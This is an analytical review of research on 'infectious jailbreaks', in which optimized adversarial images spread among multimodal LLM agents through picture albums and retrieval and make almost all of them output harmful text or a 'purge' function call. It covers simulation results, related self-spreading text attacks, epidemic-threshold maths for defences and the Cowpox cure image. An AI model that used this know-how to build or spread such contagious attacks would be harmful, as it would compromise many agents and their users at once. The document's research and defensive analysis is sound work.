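For each type of image, they drew five harmful sentences at random from the AdvBench strings that the model had handled safely. They counted only exact matches and averaged the results over the five sentences.

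The simulations measured two infection rates. The current rate is the share of agents that produce the harmful output in a given round, and the cumulative rate is the share that have done so at least once. In one set of runs, 59 of the 256 agents had written the harmful sentence by round 8, but only 36 wrote it in that round. Many of the other 23 were probably still carriers, since a carrier gives a normal reply when it answers a clean questioner. The cumulative rate can never fall, even if every agent recovers, so the current rate better shows how many agents are causing harm at a given moment.

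### Brief agents and talkative ones

Gu and colleagues tested the images under two sets of instructions. In the low-diversity version, agents pick a picture and ask a simple question, which leads to short exchanges like the one about the terrarium. In the high-diversity version, agents must act in character and explain their choices. The snooty mouse that chose the zen cushion, for example, added that it liked to unwind after a long day as the centre of attention.

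The table gives the current infection rate, in per cent, for four types of image.

| Permitted change to the picture | Low diversity, round 16 | High diversity, round 16 | Low diversity, round 24 | High diversity, round 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border 6 pixels wide | 90.6 | 81.5 | 99.1 | 98.0 |
| Border 8 pixels wide | 90.6 | 86.6 | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| Every pixel, by up to 8 | 90.4 | 82.2 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
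| Every pixel, by up to 16 | 90.6 | 82.4 | 99.2 | 98.8 |

High diversity slowed the infection but didn't stop it. The current infection rate took roughly one and a half to three rounds longer to reach 90% than it did with low diversity, and by round 24 the two rates differed by about a percentage point or less.

In the low-diversity results, the average cumulative count was the same for all four types of image: 59 agents at round 8, 240 at round 16 and 255 at round 24. Each average covers five runs with different target sentences. The most likely explanation is that every run used the same sequence of random pairings and the images almost never failed, so the infection took the same path each time.

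If so, averaging over five targets evens out differences between sentences but not luck in the pairings. For a perfect image with one initial carrier among 256 agents, the recurrence gives 9% at round 8 and 83% at round 16. The measured rates of 14% and 91% are about one round ahead. That much variation is ordinary when an outbreak starts with a single carrier, and different pairings could just as easily have put the infection a round or two behind.

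Small differences between the rows of the table don't mean much either. A second set of high-diversity runs, with the same stated settings, gave 78.1%, 88.9%, 85.5% and 89.7% at round 16, a seven-point change in the last row. But in both sets the image with the narrowest border spread most slowly, which supports Gu and colleagues' view that larger changes make the attack more efficient.

The simulations also tested whether an image computed for agents that remember three exchanges would work on agents that remember more. With histories of up to 15 exchanges, the current rate at round 16 stayed between 78% and 91%. Longer histories made border images slightly more effective and pixel images slightly less so, but history length matters less than album length.

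The attack also succeeded on 256 agents running LLaVA-1.5 13B, the larger version, on 256 running InstructBLIP 7B, another freely available model from 2023, and on a population that mixed two models. Before the attack, the larger LLaVA was hardly safer than the smaller one, violating its alignment on 24 of the 574 AdvBench strings, compared with 28.

### Compared with attacking one agent at a time

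To measure how much the spreading adds, Gu and colleagues compared the infectious image with an attacker who jailbreaks one new agent per round. Even if every attempt works, this attacker reaches only 32 of the 256 agents after 32 rounds.

For the first few rounds, while the infectious image has few carriers, an attacker who works by hand does slightly better. By calculation, a perfect image would overtake this attacker after about four rounds. In the low-diversity runs, the infectious image had reached 59 agents by round 8, when the attacker working by hand would have reached eight or nine.

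Recovery widens the gap. A picture stays in an album of ten for about 20 rounds, so an attacker who jailbreaks one agent per round would have only about 20 jailbroken agents at any time, however long the attack lasted and however large the population was.

The one-at-a-time figures are for an ideal attacker who never fails. Two other baselines, which used written instructions instead of a computed image, infected no agents.

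### Reruns by other groups

Two later papers on defences repeated the attack on LLaVA-1.5 7B with no defence in place. Both simulated 128 agents for 64 rounds.

Ma and colleagues started with four carriers. With pixel changes of up to 16, the current infection rate was 53% at round 8 and 100% at round 16. These rates are very close to the 51% and 99% that the recurrence predicts for a perfect image from the same start.

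Wu and colleagues, who used high-diversity chats, found that the infection spread much more slowly than Gu and colleagues had reported. With pixel changes of up to 8, the current infection rate was 34% at round 16, 81% at round 32 and 97% at round 50. Gu and colleagues had reported 82% at round 16 for the same type of image, in a population twice as large. A slow start by chance can't fully explain the difference, because an almost perfect image would have caught up well before round 32.

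A weaker adversarial image is a more likely reason. When Gu and colleagues compared four ways of computing the image, the best image from each produced current infection rates ranging from 33% to 81% at round 16. The speed of an outbreak therefore depends a good deal on how well the attacker computes the image.

Some of the figures Wu and colleagues report for the undefended attack should be read with caution. For the six-pixel border, they give a current rate of 61% at round 16 but a cumulative rate of 44%, although a cumulative rate can't be lower than the current one. The row for another image repeats nearly all the same numbers. The overall result is clearer, with the current rate peaking above 99% for all four types of image.

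Both groups kept the random pairing, the albums and the memory lengths of the original simulation. Their reruns show that other researchers can reproduce the result in that setting, but not that the attack would succeed in a differently designed system.

### The million-agent run

The largest simulation had 1,048,576 agents. That many agents hold about 17 million chats in 32 rounds. Each chat needs a plan, a question and an answer, so the model has to write about 50 million pieces of text. Gu and colleagues report that a run of this size took nearly a month on eight A100 graphics processors, a common data-centre chip.

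To save computation, the run started with 1,024 copies of the image and tested one harmful target instead of five. It also used the easier, low-diversity chats.

Gu and colleagues describe the million-agent simulation as starting from one randomly selected agent, both on their project page and in the caption of the paper's opening figure. They mention that 1,024 albums started with a copy of the adversarial image only later, in the description of the experiments and in the appendix.

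At round 22, the current infection rate was 96.23%. The table compares this with predictions calculated from the two equations for a perfect image that no agent loses. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the recurrence simplifies to

c_{t+1} = c_t (3 − c_t)/2,

and the solution of the differential equation becomes

c_t = 1 / (1 + 1,023 e^(−t/2)),

with c_0 = 1/1,024 in both cases.

| Round | Recurrence (calculated) | Differential equation (calculated) | Measured |
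|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4% | 12.7% | |
| 15 | 33% | 64% | |
| 20 | 88% | 96% | |
| 22 | 96.3% | 98.3% | 96.23% |

The measured rate is within a tenth of a percentage point of the recurrence's prediction. This suggests that the image in this run was nearly perfect, because the rate would have been lower if agents had often failed to retrieve the image or produce the harmful sentence. The close match is weaker evidence about which equation is right, since a slightly imperfect image could also bring the differential equation's 98.3% down to 96.2%. The two predictions also differ far more at round 15 than at round 22.

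Gu and colleagues simulated two smaller populations in the same way. With 16,384 agents and 16 starting copies, the infection rate at round 22 was 95.03%, and with 131,072 agents and 128 copies it was 96.02%. The smallest population was about half a round behind the prediction, which is within normal random variation for an outbreak that starts with only 16 copies.

These three runs can't test the claim that the time needed grows with the logarithm of the population. Each started with one agent in 1,024 carrying the image, and the equations depend only on that share, so they predict the same timing for all three. A proper test would start with one carrier every time and vary the population size, as Gu and colleagues do for 256 and 1,024 agents. The infection took longer in the larger population, as expected, and the calculated delay is three or four rounds.

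Starting with one copy of the image instead of 1,024 would add about 17 rounds. By calculation, a million-agent outbreak would pass 96% at around round 39 instead of round 22. The headline range of 27 to 31 rounds would become roughly 44 to 48, which is still very fast for a million agents.

Starting with 1,024 copies is a reasonable shortcut because an image this good would rarely die out in its first rounds. It does leave some uncertainty, since the attacker computed the image from conversations that lasted 32 rounds. In an outbreak from a single carrier, only about a third of the million agents would carry the image by round 32, and the other agents' conversations would have longer to drift from those in the sample before the image reached them.

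The reruns partly address this concern. In the slow outbreak that Wu and colleagues recorded, the current rate was still rising between rounds 32 and 50, so the image did not suddenly stop working in later conversations. But no published run has followed a million agents from one carrier to the end. The claim that one image in one album is enough at that scale is based on combining the small single-carrier runs with the large run that skipped the beginning.

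### When agents stopped writing the exact sentence

All three failed runs with a four-pixel border took place in high-diversity chats. In these runs the image spread, but few agents produced the exact target. Gu and colleagues found similar failures in high-diversity chats with colour changes smaller than 8.

When agents didn't produce the exact target sentence, their outputs were often no better, but exact matching counts them as harmless. In the run where the infection grew slowly, some agents replaced the insult at the end of the sentence with a different one. In the two runs where the infection collapsed or stayed low, agents wrote the whole sentence and then added something irrelevant, such as a request to name the colour of the sky.

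To estimate how much this missed, Gu and colleagues scored the outputs from round 31 in two ways. BLEU measures how many words and phrases two texts share, with 1 for a perfect match. Perspective, an automated rating service, scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1.

| Failed run | Average BLEU score | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Slow infection | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Sudden collapse | 0.58 | 0.63 |
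| Low throughout | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The slow infection looks like a successful attack that was not counted under exact matching. The other two are harder to judge, because an average of about 0.6 could mean that most agents wrote something fairly close to the target, or that some wrote it in full while others gave harmless replies.

Exact matching is unlikely to overcount, since an agent would hardly write one of these sentences by accident. The published rates are therefore a minimum for the share of agents whose output the image made harmful. Any undercount matters mainly for the failed runs, because in the successful ones about 98% or more of the agents matched the target exactly by round 24.

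The point at which the attack fails can also change. Ma and colleagues later limited the image's colour changes to 4, half the smallest limit in the main 2024 experiments, and every agent had still produced the harmful output at least once by round 24. They don't state how varied the chats were, so the result may be due to easier conversations as well as a better image.

### Resized, flipped and compressed pictures

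Software often processes pictures when it stores or sends them. Earlier research had found that this processing can partly undo adversarial changes, because it disturbs the exact colour values they depend on. Gu and colleagues therefore tested three random distortions: resizing the picture, flipping it left to right, and compressing it as a JPEG file, which discards fine detail.

The infection still spread. The current infection rate climbed to about 90% and then fluctuated from round to round, instead of levelling off smoothly as it had in earlier runs. One likely reason is that a random distortion can stop the image from working in one chat but not in the next.

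The attacker had two advantages in this test. They knew about the distortions in advance, so they could compute an image that worked despite them. They could also make larger changes than in the main experiments, either adding a border 16 pixels wide, which covers about 18% of the picture, or shifting every colour value by up to 32. A person would be more likely to notice changes of that size.

The result suggests that routine compression won't stop a well-prepared attacker. It doesn't show how well an image would work if the attacker hadn't planned for the distortions, and such an image might be much less effective. Gu and colleagues left stronger defenses for future work, including software meant to clean an image before the model processes it, and expected that attackers could adapt to those too.

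### Commands instead of sentences

A harmful function call, unlike a harmful sentence in a chat between simulated agents, could do direct damage because other software carries it out.

Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing the target sentence with a command to run a function called "purge" on humans. Nearly all the agents produced the command before round 24. Exact matching is a sensible criterion here because one wrong character can stop a program from parsing a command.

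In the sample code that accompanies the result, the program looks up the function named in the command and runs it, but the function is a placeholder that only prints a message saying the purge has started. The paper overstates this when it describes the agents as starting to purge humans. The experiment shows that the image can make almost every agent write a command that software could carry out. The damage in a real system would depend on which functions the agents could call and whether the software checked commands before running them. An attacker would also need to know the functions' names in advance, because the image has to contain the complete command before it enters the first album.

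## Why does an image spread where a text prompt fails?

The two baseline attacks that relied on written instructions infected no agents. A likely reason the computed image did better is that agents forward a picture as an exact copy, whereas a model that passes on text usually rewords it. Later studies of text mostly support this explanation, but the two failed attacks don't, because neither got past its first agent.

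### The two attacks that infected nobody

The visual attack relied on an earlier finding that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, could treat words written in a picture as commands. Gu and colleagues made a picture containing readable instructions for agents to select it from the album and say the harmful sentence. For the text attack, they placed a forged chat record in one agent's history, written to persuade the agent to produce the harmful sentence and pass it on.

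The harmful text never reached a second agent, so rewording can't explain why the text attack failed. Rewording can't explain the picture's failure either, because the program would have copied the picture as exactly as the infectious image if an agent had sent it. The picture probably failed because its written request to be selected had little effect on the retrieval module, which doesn't follow instructions. The model may also have ignored the command to say the sentence.

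The forged record also had less time to take effect, because it dropped out of the chat history after three rounds, far sooner than an image drops out of an album.

The comparison is also uneven because Gu and colleagues computed their image from hundreds of conversations but wrote the text by hand. A fairer test would use text optimized to spread, which two groups tried later in 2024.

### How text loses its ability to spread

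*A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) simulates towns of 6, 20 or 100 agents running Llama3-8B-chat, each with its own memory. In every chat, one agent asks a question about the town. The other retrieves the best-matching statement from its memory and uses it to answer, and the first agent stores the answer. The second agent therefore passes on text the model has written, not the retrieved statement itself.

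One agent starts with false statements, for example about which restaurant has the best food. The attacker only wants the other agents to believe these statements, which is a milder goal than a jailbreak. Men and colleagues measured success as the share of multiple-choice answers that matched the attacker's false one.

Men and colleagues first tested an existing kind of attack on single agents, which adds a computed string of words to a false statement so that the retriever will pick it. To simulate several hops, they had the model answer from the statement, used that answer as the next statement, and repeated the process for six steps. The average retrieval score fell from 0.87 at the first step to 0.67 at the second and 0.59 at the third. By then, the text scored too low to displace even irrelevant statements in another agent's memory. They call this loss "toxicity disappearing".

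The text's false claim lasted longer than its ability to spread, and after six steps the text still misled the model more often than harmless text did. In the failed image runs with narrow borders, the harmful effect disappeared before the ability to spread.

One failed chain began with a false statement that an organisation called Guiding Light was hosting a charity run, together with instructions to copy the text and a computed string. The first copy kept the name and the string but lost most of the statement and the copying instructions. At the next step, the model treated the odd words in the string as clues and wrote a paragraph guessing that the host was the Guiding Light Foundation. This paragraph kept the false answer but lost the string that had made it easy to retrieve.

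Men and colleagues added a second computed string that makes the model likely to repeat the whole text. With it, the retrieval score fell only from 0.80 to 0.72 over six steps. Asking the model to copy the text was not enough. On a scale where 1 is a perfect copy, scores averaged 0.20 for the plain statement, 0.27 with a written request to copy it, and 0.74 with the computed strings.

The table shows the highest percentage of false answers reached during 150 rounds. Each figure is an average over towns where 1%, 50% or 99% of the agents started with the correct information.

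| Town | No attacker | String for retrieval only | Strings for retrieval and copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 agents, any pair can talk | 14.7 | 97.3 | 100 |
| 20 agents, any pair can talk | 16.8 | 69.5 | 90.5 |
| 100 agents, any pair can talk | 13.2 | 32.3 | 85.2 |
| 20 agents in a line | 13.3 | 20.7 | 44.2 |
| 20 agents in a star | 14.4 | 20.0 | 38.9 |

The figures without an attacker are above zero because agents that don't know an answer sometimes guess the false one.

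The attacker's agent can talk to everyone directly in a town of six, so copying hardly matters there, but it can't reach everyone in a town of 100. Each pair talks twice in a row, so the attacker's agent has at most 75 partners in 150 rounds, and with random pairing it would typically meet only about half of the other 99 agents. A rate of 85% therefore requires the agents to pass the text on among themselves, which is good evidence that text can spread once it is built to be copied.

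The attack still spread slowly, taking 70 to 100 rounds to reach 75% in the largest town, whereas the infectious image reached 90% of 256 agents in under 20. The rules differ too much for a direct comparison, but the way each attack is retrieved may explain part of the gap. The infectious image is built to match almost any plan, whereas Men and colleagues computed a separate retrieval string for each false statement, to match one particular question. An agent therefore passes the statement on only when someone asks about that subject.

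### Text that works in an unfamiliar memory

An agent may fail to repeat a message because of what else is in its memory. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Infecting LLM Agents via Generalizable Adversarial Attack*, using groups of agents that exchange messages to complete a task. Three of them, Pang, Du and Lin, had also worked on *Agent Smith*. The team concluded that exposing one agent to an adversarial text can compromise the whole group only if the text makes agents repeat it with high probability across many different memories. Similarly, an infectious image must work with any chat history.

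Their attack searches for strings that generalize in this way. It spread strings across large collections of models and got past a defence that rewrites prompts, while existing methods often failed to find strings that could do either. Getting past the defence matters more for the comparison with images, because the defence deliberately does what models tend to do anyway when they pass text on. Rewording therefore weakens most adversarial text but isn't a reliable barrier.

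*InjecMEM* (2026) supports the point about memory, though its attack targets single agents and does not spread. Its tests filled an agent's memory with random conversations from 19 subject areas before inserting the attack. Three methods that assume a fairly fixed prompt never succeeded, while a string computed across many contexts succeeded 76.6% of the time on one measure and 35.6% on another.

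### Newer models copy text on request

In 2024, Men and colleagues needed a computed string to make Llama3-8B copy a text faithfully, but by 2026 ordinary English could be enough. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this with chains of agents that meet in pairs, exchange messages and then lose everything except their saved files. A language model repeatedly revised the messages, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best.

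Some messages changed as they spread, which Papadopoulos and colleagues compare to the game of telephone. One began as an argument for American dominance and kept spreading after it had turned into a remark about agents depending on common computer infrastructure. Messages that asked agents to copy them word for word mostly avoided this drift, and their infection rates stayed roughly constant after a small early drop.

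Spread also depended heavily on where an agent saved the message. Some agents saved it in a file that the software loads into the model's instructions at the start of every session, and they infected 55% of the agents they met. Agents that saved it in other files infected only 17%, usually because they never mentioned it. The choice of file has much the same effect as retrieval does for an image.

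A stable rate of 55% would be enough for exponential growth if each infected agent met at least two clean ones. But these chains favoured the attacker. When Papadopoulos and colleagues passed the messages through posts on a simulated social network, agents trusted the messages less and diluted them in their own posts. The same search then found no text that spread.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions also made the agent almost immune to infectious text prompts. The warning works because a text prompt spreads only if the model reads it and follows the instruction to repeat it. An infectious image can spread without this step because the program sends whatever picture the retrieval module returns. A similar warning might stop an agent from writing the harmful sentence, but it would be unlikely to stop the image from spreading unless it also changed the agent's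 plans enough to affect retrieval.

### What happens when something restores the text

If text spreads poorly because agents copy it inaccurately, an attack should spread further when something repairs the text at each hop. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes close to testing this. It simulates personal assistants that have private memories and never talk to one another, so text can pass between them only through documents that their users share.

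In one version of the attack, the assistants have to remember the text and reproduce it in new documents on their own. A single document fully infected 21% of the assistants, which means they stored both the attacker's goal and enough of the instructions to spread it. The text reached a second assistant in 30% of runs and a third in 12%. Most of the loss in this version occurred because assistants left the text out of what they wrote, and less of it was due to paraphrasing.

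In the other version, assistants send their documents to a server that the attacker controls, which inserts a fresh copy of the text. This fully infected between 32% and 73% of assistants, depending on the model. In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three starting documents, the attack reached from 60% to nearly all of them.

The comparison isn't clean, because the unaided version ran on a different model and had a modest search budget. The two most resistant models in the assisted version, at 32% and 37%, weren't far above the unaided 21%. The server puts a perfect copy in every document it returns, but that doesn't help the attacker if an assistant doesn't save the instructions or doesn't use the server later. On one model, 98% of assistants stored the attacker's goal, but only 71% also kept the means of spreading it. The content also outlasted the ability to spread in the towns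 of Men and colleagues.

### What is specific to images

To spread, an image or a text must stay in memory, be selected for forwarding and still work when it arrives. Text has no particular disadvantage in staying in memory. In one simulation in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led, directly or through other assistants, to 22 of the run's 30 infections. Selection is harder when a text has to match a particular question, but a file that the software always loads doesn't need to match one.

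The clearest difference is that an image can be copied exactly, which matters more the further an outbreak spreads. While carriers of a perfect image are rare, a third of the carriers after each round are new, so the average number of hops from the original rises by one every three rounds. By this calculation, a typical copy is about eleven hops from the original once an outbreak has grown from one agent to a million. The strings that Men and colleagues tested without a copying mechanism could no longer spread by the third step. In the equations for the image, β can stay the same at every hop because every copy is identical. For text that degrades, β would fall with each hop, and the outbreak could stop even though the first few agents were easily infected.

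Exact copying comes from the design of the system, though, not from the use of images. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that some memory systems also store incoming text verbatim, so that "the architecture does the copying". If agents sent each other descriptions of their images instead of the files, an infectious image would probably stop working the first time it was passed on.

An image has one advantage over text in any system. The attacker can adjust the same colour values for retrieval and harmful output together. Men and colleagues had to compute their retrieval and copying strings separately, because the retriever and the language model divide text into different units. Adding the copying string also made the text slightly harder to retrieve.

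## Under what condition does the infection die out?

The infection dies out if β ≤ 2γ, where β is the chance that a questioner carrying the image passes it to a clean answerer, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a round. Gu and colleagues derived this condition and offered it as a test for defences. In their model, any defence that lowers β or raises γ enough to meet the condition will eventually bring the share of carriers to zero, however many agents carried the image at the start.

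### The proof

The recurrence for the share of carriers can be rearranged as

c_{t+1} = c_t × (1 + β/2 − γ − βc_t/2).

If β ≤ 2γ, then β/2 − γ is zero or negative, so the bracket is at most 1 − βc_t/2. As long as β is above zero and some carriers remain, this is less than 1, and the share falls every round. It can't fall below zero, so it must approach some limit L. At the limit the share no longer changes, which requires

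L × (β/2 − γ − βL/2) = 0.

The solutions are L = 0 and L = 1 − 2γ/β. When β ≤ 2γ, the second is zero or negative, and since a share can't be negative, the limit is zero.

If β is zero, the image can't spread, and the number of carriers is multiplied by 1 − γ each round. The infection therefore dies out unless γ is also zero, in which case the number of carriers stays the same.

When β is greater than 2γ, the second solution is positive, and the share of carriers moves towards it from above or below. Ma and colleagues restate this as a steady rise in the infection rate, which is true only while the rate is below that level. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, if every agent starts out carrying the image, the share of carriers drops to 90% in one round and keeps falling towards 75%. A falling infection rate therefore does not prove that a defence meets the condition.

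### Where the factor of two comes from

A carrier can pass the image on only when it is the questioner, which happens in half of all rounds. While carriers are rare, each one therefore creates an average of β/2 new carriers per round and loses its own copy with probability γ. The infection can't grow if γ is at least β/2. If carriers could infect their partners in either role, γ would have to be at least β, so a defence would need to remove the image twice as fast.

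This condition is equivalent to R_0 ≤ 1, where R_0 = β/(2γ) is the basic reproduction ratio. Epidemiologists knew this threshold long before AI agents existed. *Analysis, Prediction, and Control of Epidemics* (2021) attributes the general result to Kermack and McKendrick, pioneers of mathematical epidemiology, and *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) notes that the same model applies to computer viruses. Gu and colleagues contributed the connection between the model and agents' albums and retrieval.

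Since β is a probability and can't exceed 1, removing the image from half of all carriers every round is always enough in this model, even if the image never fails to spread. With Gu and colleagues' default values of β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, a defender could raise γ to 0.4 or lower β to 0.2 to end the infection, or combine the two, for example by halving β and doubling γ.

The timing of the removal also matters. In the recurrence, only agents that already carried the image at the start of a round can lose it in that round. Suppose instead that a clean-up runs after the chats and also covers the agents that have just received the image. The share of carriers then becomes

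c_{t+1} = (1 − γ) × (c_t + βc_t(1 − c_t)/2),

and the infection dies out if (1 − γ)(1 + β/2) ≤ 1. For a perfect image, this requires removing a third of the copies each round instead of half.

The condition does not include α, the chance that a carrier produces harmful output. A filter that blocked harmful output would lower α, but the image would keep spreading through the albums. If the filter later failed, most of the agents could already be carriers.

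### How long recovery takes

The guarantee concerns the long run, and at the threshold itself the long run is very long. When β = 2γ, Gu and colleagues' differential equation has the solution

c_t = 2c_0 / (2 + c_0βt).

If β = 0.8, γ = 0.4 and half the agents carry the image at the start, then 1/c_t = 2 + 0.4t, where c_t is the share of carriers after t rounds. That share takes 245 rounds to fall to 1% and another 250 to fall to 0.5%.

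The decline is slow because each carrier almost exactly replaces itself. The number of carriers shrinks only because some of them send the image to agents that already have it, and this happens less often as carriers become rarer.

A slightly higher recovery rate makes a large difference. The figures in the table below are calculated from the recurrence, which is a few rounds faster than the differential equation. They assume β = 0.8, α = 0.95 and a population of 1,000 agents, half of them carriers at the start.

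| Recovery rate γ | Rounds until 1% carry the image | Harmful outputs before then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | never (levels off at 25%) | no limit |
| 0.4 (the threshold) | 241 | about 9,000 |
| 0.5 | 26 | about 2,400 |
| 0.8 | 7 | about 900 |

Below the threshold, the decline is eventually exponential. With γ = 0.5, the number of carriers falls by about a tenth per round once they are rare. At the threshold, the share of carriers still tends to zero, but so slowly that the total number of harmful outputs in the equation grows without limit. A defence could therefore satisfy the condition and still allow a great deal of harm.

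An attack that starts with a single carrier ends much sooner. *Endemic infectious states below the epidemic threshold and beyond herd immunity* (2022) calculates the average length of an outbreak that begins with one case in the SIS model. For a large population below the threshold, the formula reduces to

T = −ln(1 − R_0) / (β/2)

in the notation used here. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, R_0 is 0.8 and the average outbreak lasts about four rounds. This is only approximate for agents that chat in rounds. It does show that a defence just below the threshold is much better at stopping new outbreaks than at ending one that has already reached half the population.

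### Album length and recovery

Without a defence, an agent loses the image only when |B| newer pictures have arrived, which takes about 2|B| rounds. This suggests a recovery rate of

γ ≈ 1/(2|B|).

Putting this into the condition for spread, β > 2γ, gives β|B| > 1.

At the start of an outbreak, the same result holds without assuming a constant γ. An agent asks one question on average between answers, so a carrier asks about |B| questions before the image drops out. Each time, it passes the image on with probability β. While carriers are so rare that they almost never meet, each one therefore creates β|B| new carriers on average.

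With albums of ten pictures, the module must retrieve the image more than one time in ten for it to spread. This threshold is low because the module always returns exactly one picture, so it retrieves the average picture one time in ten. Any image it retrieves more often than average can start to spread, and an infectious image is designed to be retrieved almost every time.

The same reasoning applies to shorter albums. With two pictures, the average picture is retrieved half the time, and an infectious image must be retrieved more often than that. Shortening the album speeds up recovery, but it also leaves fewer pictures that could be retrieved instead of the infectious one.

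The infectious image loses its advantage completely only if each agent's album holds a single picture. A questioner would then always send that picture, so the infectious image would spread no better than any other. Its number of copies would rise and fall by chance, and a single copy among 256 agents would have a 1 in 256 chance of taking over the population. Retrieval would also serve no purpose, because an agent would have only one picture to choose from.

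### What happened with shorter albums

Gu and colleagues tested albums of two to ten pictures in a population of 256 agents, with high-diversity chats and one initial carrier. The table gives the range across their four types of image, each averaged over five target sentences. The last column is calculated for a perfect image, assuming a constant γ of 1/(2|B|), which gives a long-run infection level of 1 − 1/|B|.

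| Album length | Current infection rate at round 16 | Round when it reached 90% | Long-run level with constant γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44–56% | 23.0–23.8 | 50% |
| 4 | 72–80% | 18.2–19.0 | 75% |
| 6 | 86–90% | 16.2–18.0 | 83% |
| 8 | 86–90% | 16.4–18.0 | 88% |
| 10 | 78–90% | 16.6–18.4 | 90% |

An album of two images delayed the infection by about five to seven rounds compared with an album of ten. Gu and colleagues call the spread noticeably restrained, which fairly describes its speed. But the infection still reached 90% of the agents, whereas a constant γ would have limited it to 50%.

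Albums of six slowed the infection no more than albums of ten, and slowed it less for the image with the narrowest border. Gu and colleagues suggest this is because a longer album contains more harmless pictures, which are sometimes chosen over the infectious one. This is plausible, but for the other three images the rates at lengths six, eight and ten are too close to show a clear trend.

### Why a constant recovery rate fails

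The rate does not stay constant because each new copy a carrier receives restarts the count. Carriers rarely receive new copies early in an outbreak, but often do once most agents carry the image.

A model from research on contagion describes this situation better. Dodds and Watts (2005), in *A Generalized Model of Social and Biological Contagion*, consider individuals who remember their last T contacts. In one version, a person stays infected as long as at least one of those contacts passed on the infection. If p is the chance that an infected contact does so, the long-run infected share φ satisfies

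φ = 1 − (1 − pφ)^T.

An album works the same way, with its last |B| received pictures in place of the last T contacts. A picture that arrives is infectious with probability βc, because the questioner has to be a carrier and the module has to retrieve the image. An agent is clean only if all |B| pictures were harmless, so the long-run share of carriers satisfies

c = 1 − (1 − βc)^|B|.

Agents receive pictures only every second round on average, which slows the process but doesn't change this level.

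For albums of two, the positive solution is c = (2β − 1)/β². An image with β = 0.8 reaches 94% of the agents, compared with 37.5% under a constant γ. A perfect image reaches all of them. The true share for an imperfect image may be higher, because an agent whose two pictures are both copies of that image has nothing else to send.

Dodds and Watts find a threshold of p = 1/T, which corresponds to β|B| = 1. The album model and the constant-γ model therefore give the same condition for an image to start spreading, but different predictions of how far it spreads.

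For a perfect image and albums of two, one can also calculate the course of the outbreak from the chat rules. Let n_t be the share of agents whose newest picture is the infectious one. When an agent answers, its newest picture becomes the older of the two, and the one it receives is infectious with probability c_t. The agent is clean afterwards only if both are harmless. Averaging over questioners, whose albums don't change, and answerers gives

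c_{t+1} = c_t + n_t(1 − c_t)/2,

n_{t+1} = (n_t + c_t)/2.

The first equation has no negative term, so the expected share of carriers never falls. Individual agents lose the image, but others gain it at least as fast.

If one of 256 agents starts as a carrier, these equations predict that 28% of agents will be carriers in round 16 and more than 90% in round 25. With a constant γ of 0.25, the share is 11% in round 16 and never exceeds 50%. The infection spread slightly faster in the simulations than in the album model, reaching 44% to 56% in round 16 and 90% by about round 23. An outbreak that starts from a single agent can easily run two or three rounds ahead by chance.

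### Ending an established outbreak

The threshold is more useful for predicting whether an outbreak will start than whether an established one will end. As fresh copies of the image arrive, the recovery rate γ falls well below its initial value of about 1/(2|B|). A defender who estimated γ from album length could conclude that the population was safe or only partly at risk when nearly all of it would become infected.

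The chance of retrieval can change as well. In a population where every agent carries a perfect image, each new picture is a copy of it, so after ten more answers an agent's album contains only copies. The module then returns the infectious image whatever the plan is. A defender might have prevented the outbreak at the start by changing the agents' instructions so that their plans no longer matched the image, but the same change would have no effect once the albums contained no harmless pictures.

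Simulations by Ma and colleagues provide some evidence of this narrowing. They used entropy to measure the variety of pictures that agents retrieved. Entropy is zero when every agent retrieves the same picture. Without a defence, it fell quickly towards zero, so by then nearly all the pictures entering the albums must have been copies of the infectious image.

A defender therefore has to remove copies or add harmless pictures, not just wait for new images to replace old ones in the albums. If a defence deletes the image from half of all carriers in each round, the condition holds even during a large outbreak, because this deletion doesn't depend on the queue. An agent with several copies counts as recovered only if the defence deletes all of them.

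### Meeting the condition in practice

The condition gives defenders a target but no way of reaching it. No experiment in the 2024 paper brought real agents below the threshold. Gu and colleagues simulated populations in which the infection died out, but they chose the values of β and γ instead of measuring them in chatting agents. They called the design of a practical defence an "open and urgent question".

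An attacker can also change β and γ. A defence that achieves γ = 0.3 will stop an image with β = 0.6, but not one with β = 0.8, whose infections would settle at 25% of the population. Only a γ of at least 0.5 works for every possible β. Even then, the attacker might design an image that is harder to detect, which would lower γ. The proof assumes that β and γ are fixed, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to the defence.

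The model also assumes that the attacker inserts the image only once. Suppose the attacker instead inserts one new copy every round into a large population with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.5. Each copy leads to an average of 1/(γ − β/2) = 10 carrier-rounds, where a carrier-round is one agent carrying the image for one round. The population would then have about ten carriers at any time. The infection would never quite disappear, but the number of carriers would not grow with the population, so the defence would still be worthwhile.

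Wu and colleagues took up the problem in 2025 with their cure image, which they designed to lower β and raise γ.

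## Can a cure that spreads by itself restore the population?

In simulations by Wu and colleagues, a cure image spread through a mostly infected population and ended almost all the harmful output. But about nine in ten agents had already produced the harmful sentence at least once.

The defence is called Cowpox, after the mild cattle disease used to make the first smallpox vaccine. It is for systems where the defender controls only a few agents, for instance because the rest run on other people's phones or cars. The defended agents make the cure, and the others spread it without any change to their software.

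### How a defended agent makes a cure

A defended agent chats like any other, except that a language model checks its answers for harmful content. If the check flags an answer, the agent computes a cure image and replaces the suspect image in its album with the cure. The cure then spreads through ordinary chats, as the infectious image does.

The agent computes the cure much as the attacker computes the infectious image. Gu and colleagues matched the infectious image to plans from harmless conversations, whereas Wu and colleagues match the cure to plans that reflect a chat history containing harmful text, so that it targets recently infected agents.

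The defended agent can start from the infectious image itself and raise its retrieval score further. The full version of this method also pushes the model's output away from the harmful sentence. Wu and colleagues found that they could usually skip that part, because the image stops triggering the harmful sentence as its retrieval score rises. They compare this to a neural network that loses an old skill while learning a new one. A simpler explanation is that the harmful sentence depends on very precise colour values, as the failed attacks with narrow borders suggest, and changing the image for any other purpose disturbs them.

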